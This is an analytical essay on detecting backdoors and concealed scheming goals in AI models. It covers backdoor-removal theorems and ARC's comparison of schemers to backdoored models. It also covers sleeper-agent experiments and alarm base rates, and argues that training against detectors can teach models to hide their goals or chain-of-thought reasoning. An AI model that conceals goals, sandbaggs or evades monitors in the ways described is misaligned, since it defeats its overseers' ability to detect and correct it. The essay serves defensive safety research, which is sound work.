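The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last three digits, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find 270 + 450 reliably, a user can pick a random number, say 615, and run the program on 270 + 615 and 450 − 615. The correct results are 885 and 835 (−165 plus 1,000). The user then runs it on 885 + 835, for which the correct result is 720. All three results are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common final result reduces the chance of error to about 1%. The program is almost never run on the original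 sum, so it doesn't matter if someone has tampered with its answer to that sum.

A similar method works for a machine-learning model if the true labels are close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input, chosen so that each point on its own is a typical random input. If the model gives 50 at a distance of 4 from the input and 56 at a distance of 6, the value rises by 3 per unit, so the answer at the input itself should be 38. The defender repeats this along other lines and uses the median, even if the model's own answer at the input was 90. This works because a model with wrong answers at many random points would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

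The defender doesn't need any labelled data for this, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee a final error of at most δ, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, small errors can grow 2,000-fold. An attacker can also push the corrected answer up or down within the allowed error. Goldwasser and colleagues have an improved version that prevents a systematic push and magnifies errors somewhat less, but it needs some labelled data and assumes that the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

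The method extends to polynomials of degree d by using d + 1 points on each line, but the errors can grow by a factor of around (nd²)ᵈ. With 100 variables and degree 3, this is about 700 million before constant factors, so the guarantee is useful only if the model is already extremely accurate on most inputs.

For another class, called Fourier-heavy functions, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Write each input bit as +1 or −1. Any function of the bits is then a weighted sum of products of bits, and it is Fourier-heavy if none of the non-zero weights is very small. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

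½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Suppose the true label is this majority vote, the input has 20 bits, and someone has changed the model's answer on one of the roughly one million possible inputs. This changes each weight by at most about two in a million, so the defender can still find the four products that matter by querying the model. The defender then estimates their weights from trusted data and builds a new model from them. This removes the backdoor because the new model doesn't copy any individual answers from the old one.

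This class includes functions that depend on only a few of the bits, and decision trees with only a few levels. For functions of n bits that involve products of up to log₂ n bits, removing a backdoor takes polynomial time, while the fastest known general method for learning such functions from random examples takes around n^(log n) time. However, the suspect model must have an error rate of around 1/n² or less, which is about one error in a million for 1,000 bits.

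All these methods need only output access. They work even if the attacker chooses the input, whereas in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the trigger is random. The defender's aim is also easier here, because the corrected answer must be accurate on average and essentially independent of any backdoor but doesn't have to match the output of a particular original model.

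In exchange, the defender has to assume something about the task. A few labelled samples are enough to check a model's accuracy, but the defender usually has to trust that the true labels are close to a linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy function. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could work on real models, but their theorems also require inputs spread evenly over the whole space of possible inputs. For the digit classifier, that would mean images made of random pixels, which almost never look like digits.

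## Whether results about planted backdoors carry over to concealed goals

Researchers deliberately planted almost all the hidden behaviour described so far. It takes a further argument to apply results about planted behaviour to a goal that arises in training and that a model then has reason or pressure to conceal. Some people have argued that the results carry over, and others that they don't.

The reassuring argument goes like this:

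1. Someone who deliberately hides a backdoor hides it at least as well as training pressure would hide a goal.
2. New detectors still find the backdoors that such people hide.
3. So new detectors would find a concealed goal.

The worrying argument goes like this:

1. Some backdoors defeat every detector that runs in a feasible amount of time.
2. A scheming model is a kind of backdoored model.
3. So a scheming model's goal may be impossible to detect.

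### Do attackers hide things better than training would?

An attacker can train a model directly to evade a detector and measure the result. Ordinary training optimizes only the training score, so it doesn't push the model's internals to look normal unless a detector contributes to that score. Given the same detectors and the same effort, a deliberately hidden backdoor should therefore be at least as hard to detect as a concealed goal that arises as a side effect of training.

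But the attackers in these experiments worked under restrictions that wouldn't apply to a hidden goal. In the 2022 competition, the organisers chose the triggers and required the backdoors to work more than 97% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues' evasive Harry Potter backdoor worked at most 48% of the time, which they counted as a defeat for the attacker. A schemer that acted on only one good opportunity in a hundred might be just as dangerous as one that always acted, and would give an inspector far fewer chances to catch it.

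A bigger problem is that something can be hard to find even if nobody has hidden it. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, activation-based detectors did worse on the backdoor that responded to software engineers than on the one trained to evade them. A model's goal could therefore be harder to find than a backdoor that attackers have deliberately hidden.

### Do new detectors still find what attackers hide?

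Two new detectors ranked the evasive networks perfectly in the competition's final round, and later groups recovered the signal from evasive language models. In each case the detector came after the attack, but Haselhorst and colleagues did let an attacker respond to the detector, with mixed results. Other searches failed, including those by every team in TrojAI's October 2024 round and by the blue team in the sandbagging games.

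The evidence supports only the weaker claim that later detectors caught many of the backdoors that had evaded earlier ones. This is encouraging evidence that traces exist, but a developer has to find the right trace before releasing the model, usually without examples of what it is looking for.

### Would training produce an undetectable goal?

The worrying argument starts from proofs that undetectable backdoors exist in a few kinds of model, and in any model whose maker obfuscates it. A schemer's goal may therefore be undetectable too, but the proofs don't establish how likely that is. To estimate that, we would need to know whether the goal is hidden in a similar way to the backdoors in the proofs.

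Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how trained networks work.

However, an algorithm can sometimes classify networks that people can't understand. Nobody could understand the competition's digit networks, yet Exness used simple statistics to identify the backdoored ones almost perfectly. If training only makes networks hard for people to understand, the proofs don't establish whether a detector could find a goal in one.

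As ARC points out, the proofs about model-level detection also do not rule out input-time detection. But ARC's results show that input-time detection is infeasible too under worst-case assumptions, at least for a defender who sees only the finished model.

### Where ARC's analogy breaks down

The premise that a scheming model is a kind of backdoored model comes from ARC, whose researchers have also been clear about its flaws. In their formal game, D corresponds to the distribution of training inputs, f to a fully cooperative model, f* to the deceptively aligned one, and x* to an input on which f* stops cooperating. The number ε is then the share of training inputs on which f and f* would behave differently.

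At first sight, this makes their main theorem good news. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and is trained on about a billion examples. If it misbehaved on a fraction ε = 10⁻⁸ of inputs, it would misbehave about ten times during training, and training would correct it. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have an ε below about 10⁻⁹. ARC takes a neural network's VC dimension to be similar to its number of parameters, so a defender with unlimited computing time can start to recognise triggers at roughly the same ε.

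ARC doubts that the relearning defence would transfer, because the defence's fresh models avoid learning the backdoor only if the trigger is random and so almost never appears in their samples. A schemer's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training, so it isn't random. A conversation that convinces a model it has left training may also be unlike anything in the defender's sample, and the fresh models' answers to it would then be little better than guesses.

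Relearning could also recreate the problem, because the fresh models are trained by a process much like the one that produced the suspect. If that process led to scheming once, it could do so again. ARC has the same worry about other ways of making a model more "normal". Working out how to achieve a goal may be a more general strategy than following a collection of habits, so methods that favour general strategies might favour schemers. Prasanna and colleagues' imitators picked up hidden behaviours from everyday answers alone, which shows how easily relearning can copy unwanted behaviour.

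The analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the defender, because a developer can watch the whole of training. ARC suggests that training records might reveal as much as the attacker's secret key would in ARC's impossibility proof. In a talk for ARC, Hilton recommended examining the training data and the model during training to see when the bad behaviour enters. The comparison with a key is loose, though, because a key is a short string that reveals the answer, while the records of a long training run may contain nothing as easy to use.

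ARC would like to see versions of the game that are closer to scheming. For example, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets some hard-to-check condition, much as a schemer might wait for evidence that a tester couldn't easily fake. The defender could also receive a record of the attacker's computations, to represent a developer who has watched the training.

### One model and nothing to compare it with

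The competition's finalists ranked 1,000 networks, half of them backdoored. A developer usually has one new model and some earlier versions of it, but no collection of known schemers, so it can't compute a detector's AUROC, choose a cut-off that catches most schemers, or train a classifier on them.

Smith and colleagues think a detector built on simple examples might work on strategic deception, much as a direction derived from a single pair of prompts can steer a model's behaviour surprisingly well. But they object that nobody could currently show that it works, and that a developer would need to show this before doing anything as costly as pausing a release.

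If researchers train a practice model to hold a false belief and then to hide it, they can no longer check the belief by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect other behaviour. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman might refuse to say so but still word its answers differently.

One reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, an essay on whether to use detectors in training, argued that a model organism of a schemer that evades all monitoring is "formally impossible", because nobody can tell such a schemer from an aligned model. That is right for schemers that arise on their own. Planted backdoors partly avoid this problem, because the person who planted one knows it is there even if every detector misses it. But that person doesn't know whether the backdoor resembles a naturally occurring goal.

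A model with a concealed goal may also have no clean counterpart. Someone who plants a backdoor can train the same model without it, but perhaps nobody knows how to train the "fully cooperative model" in ARC's analogy. If every run of a training method produced the same hidden goal, there would be no second population of models to compare, so even the total variation distance would be undefined.

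### A goal without parts of its own

A planted backdoor is usually a small addition to a model that already works, and many detectors look for signs of that addition. A concealed goal might instead use the same mechanisms as the model's ordinary planning.

Smith and colleagues use the example of a chess program to show that behaviour can follow a pattern without the pattern having a single internal cause. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. But the program doesn't need any component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds them through the same search that produces all its other moves. If deception came out of a general planning process in this way, a probe might have no consistent feature to detect. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite like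 this.

ARC's research relies on the opposite possibility. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers an AI system that predicts sensor readings. Normally it predicts good readings because things will go well, but if someone tampers with the sensors, it predicts good readings because the tampering will fake them. The system makes similar predictions for different reasons, and ARC has looked for training methods that exploit the difference.

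A schemer's most distinctive component might be the one that works out whether the model is in training. Christiano and colleagues think a method for spotting this component should transfer well to deceptive alignment, though they have few examples of such methods even for simple models. An honest model may also notice when it is being tested, so the developer would need to know how the model uses that conclusion.

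When Smith and colleagues wrote in late 2025, inspectors had the easier option of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Models struggled to carry out complicated deception without planning it there, so the plan was usually visible. Smith and colleagues expected this method to become less reliable as models learned to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

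### What an alarm would mean

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose a detector flags 99% of scheming models and 1% of other models, and one model in 1,000 is scheming. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are scheming, and the detector flags 99 of those. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 others. The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

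The result depends heavily on how common scheming is:

| Share of models that are scheming | Alarms that are right | Schemers among models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 4 | 97% | 0.3% |

The bottom row corresponds to Carlsmith's rough estimate of 25%, which applies only to models that meet certain conditions. Nobody knows the true figure, so two developers could see the same alarm and reasonably disagree about whether it is probably false.

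An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful, because it raises the probability of scheming 90-fold, which easily justifies a closer look. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 91%, provided the detectors' errors were independent. They may not be, since a single harmless oddity, such as a natural trojan, could set off both.

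The 1% false-alarm rate is itself hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer would have to test about 300 harmless models and get no false alarms. No developer has 300 frontier models that it knows to be harmless. A developer could test smaller models instead, but would then have to assume that the rate is the same for larger ones.

The odds can be even worse for input-time detection. If a service handles a million requests a day and one of them triggers a hidden goal, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms for that one request.

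A developer also has to persuade other people to act. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince people to take strong and expensive measures unless the model has also done something visibly wrong. Such evidence could still help in other ways, for example by letting researchers test methods of preventing or removing misalignment.

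### The case for studying planted models anyway

Researchers who build model organisms know many of these objections. In the interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Filan put some of them to Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Hubinger conceded that results from such models may not carry over, just as treatments that work in mice often fail in people, but argued that the models give researchers something concrete to study.

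Hubinger also argued that the sleeper agents share an important causal step with real schemers. Some of them wrote out reasoning about how to behave well in training so that they could misbehave later, and their behaviour depended on this reasoning. When the researchers edited it, the models followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt.

Filan objected that an actor improvising the part of a chef has quite different motives from a chef. Hubinger largely agreed, and thought the models were probably still following an instruction to be deceptive. But a real schemer would also start with some other motive and then decide that playing along served it best. Researchers can study how well that decision survives safety training, whatever the original motive was.

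The experiment also settled a question that argument had not. Hubinger reports that half the people who discussed the work thought safety training set in 2023 would obviously leave the 2024 behaviour unchanged, while the other half expected the training to remove it. The result depended largely on model size. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

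Hubinger conceded more about the study of models' internals, which many backdoor detectors rely on. He acknowledged that results from the sleeper agents' activations might not hold for a model whose scheming arose naturally. He was also sceptical of anyone who claimed to know whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove than the planted kind.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes judging such experiments by how much unrealistic steering they need. At one extreme, researchers train the bad behaviour in directly, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the other, it appears despite developers' efforts to avoid it, which is evidence about how likely it is. Evasive backdoors are close to the first extreme.

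Artificial backdoors are better at refuting claims about a detector than at supporting them. One backdoor that evades a detector, however artificial, disproves the claim that the detector catches anything a model might be hiding. Catching many artificial backdoors wouldn't prove that claim, because they might all differ from a natural goal in the same way.

### When training selects for concealment

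A detector creates training pressure to evade it only when its results affect which model the developer ends up with. The developer creates this pressure most directly by penalising the model during training whenever the detector flags it. Retraining flagged models until they pass has a similar effect, and choosing the version or training method with the best detector score has a weaker one. If nobody acts on the detector's results, a goal that doesn't affect the training score can remain detectable by a probe, because training doesn't reward hiding it.

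A model that understood its situation could have its own reason to hide even without this feedback. It could choose its words carefully, but disguising its activations is a separate ability that it would have to acquire.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* contains a simple model of the effect of feedback. Suppose that a training method produces an aligned model 30% of the time, a schemer that the detector can catch 60% of the time, and a schemer that it can't catch 10% of the time. The developer can respond to an alarm in several ways:

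| Response to an alarm | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Discard the model and start again | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Train against the detector | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the bottom row, I​ have​ assumed​ that

 training turns a third of the detectable schemers into aligned models and the rest into undetectable ones.

Starting again makes an aligned model much more likely, but also makes an undetectable schemer more likely, because the alarm removes only the schemers that it can catch. Training against the detector can do better or worse than this, depending on how far it favours alignment over better hiding. The essay measures this with a coefficient R, which is the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training, divided by the same ratio before. If A, W and S are the original shares of aligned models, detectable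 schemers and undetectable schemers, the share of undetectable schemers afterwards is

S / (S + R · A)

This is no higher than the original S only if S + R · A is at least 1. Since A + W + S = 1, the condition is

R ≥ 1 + W / A

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3, but it is only 1/3 in the bottom row of the table. If 80% of models were aligned and 10% were detectable schemers, an R of 1.125 would be enough. So the more often a detector catches schemers, the more cautious a developer should be about training against the detector.

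*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for discarding flagged models with an analogy in which two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them, without warning, to translate "I want a million pounds", and soon finds someone who speaks French. Bob announces the same question on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the answer before being tested.

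Discarding models has limits too. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Training runs are also not independent, as *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out. The same people design them using similar data and ideas, so each failure is evidence that the next run will fail. If a run costs $10 billion, the developer may not be able to afford many attempts.

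That essay also disputes the idea that training on a detector is always a mistake. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Suppose 10% of models are aligned, and aligned models are nine times as likely as misaligned models to pass a detector that the developer has kept out of training. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose that training on the detector raises the share of aligned models to 40% but leaves them only twice as likely as misaligned models to pass. A model that passes then has a 57% chance of being aligned, so training on the detector was worth it. If the share of aligned models rises only to 20%, that chance is 33%, and the developer would have done better to keep the detector out of training.

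In experiments from 2025 and 2026, including those in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training pressure either made models more honest or taught them to look honest, depending on the detector and the training.

### Keeping a detector out of training

These results favour keeping at least some detectors out of training. Zvi takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which is never to train on the signal that reveals misbehaviour. One reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* wanted to keep monitors as far from training as possible, while another thought it reasonable to train against frequent and individually minor failures, such as sandbagging.

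A developer could compromise by training against some detectors and reserving others for a final check. This would also give a rough estimate of R, since the reserved detectors might show whether training had removed the misbehaviour or only hidden it. The check works only if the reserved detectors don't share the weaknesses of the ones used in training, which is hard to establish.

Developers can also feed a signal into training by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already found a separate, smaller error. Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the chain of thought, but anyone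 who did rely on it would have had less reason to trust it.

Redwood thinks reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of inputs are faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing them all. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

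### Keeping records of training

ARC's argument about secret keys gives developers a reason to save training data and intermediate versions of a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. The paper is mainly about attackers who try to give a model a secret loyalty, and the records would make it harder for them to add data unnoticed. Auditors could also use the records to decide what to look for. Companies may have to build the record-keeping systems well before they need them.

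Versions of a model saved during training would also help trace a goal that nobody planted. Suppose a detector flags the finished model but not the first of 1,000 saved versions. If the goal appeared at one point and stayed, an inspector can find that point by testing about ten versions, halving the range each time. The training data from just before that point would be a good place to look for a cause. A goal that developed gradually might have no such starting point, and the method fails if the detector misses the goal in every version.

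### Testing against opponents who adapt

A detector's score against a fixed set of backdoors shows little about how well it would do against attackers who had studied it. Forethought proposes a contest in rounds. The defenders first commit to their methods, and the attackers then try to beat them, with more data and more access to the model if they need it. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers commit to their method and the defenders respond. If the defenders can't recover, the organisers give them further advantages, such as more computing power or the last move, and record which ones the defenders needed.

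Such contests would show how much an audit depends on secrecy. If attackers win only when they can practise against the exact audit, a company can protect itself by restricting who knows the details. It would also have to keep those details out of its models' training data, since a scheming model could use them too.

The contests most relevant to scheming would include models with no password. Forethought describes a secretly loyal model that pursues its goal all the time and uses its own judgement about when to act. To test whether auditors can catch one, Forethought suggests a setting in which neither the attackers nor the defenders fully know what situations the model will face after release, so the attackers can't prepare the model for each situation and the defenders can't check them all.
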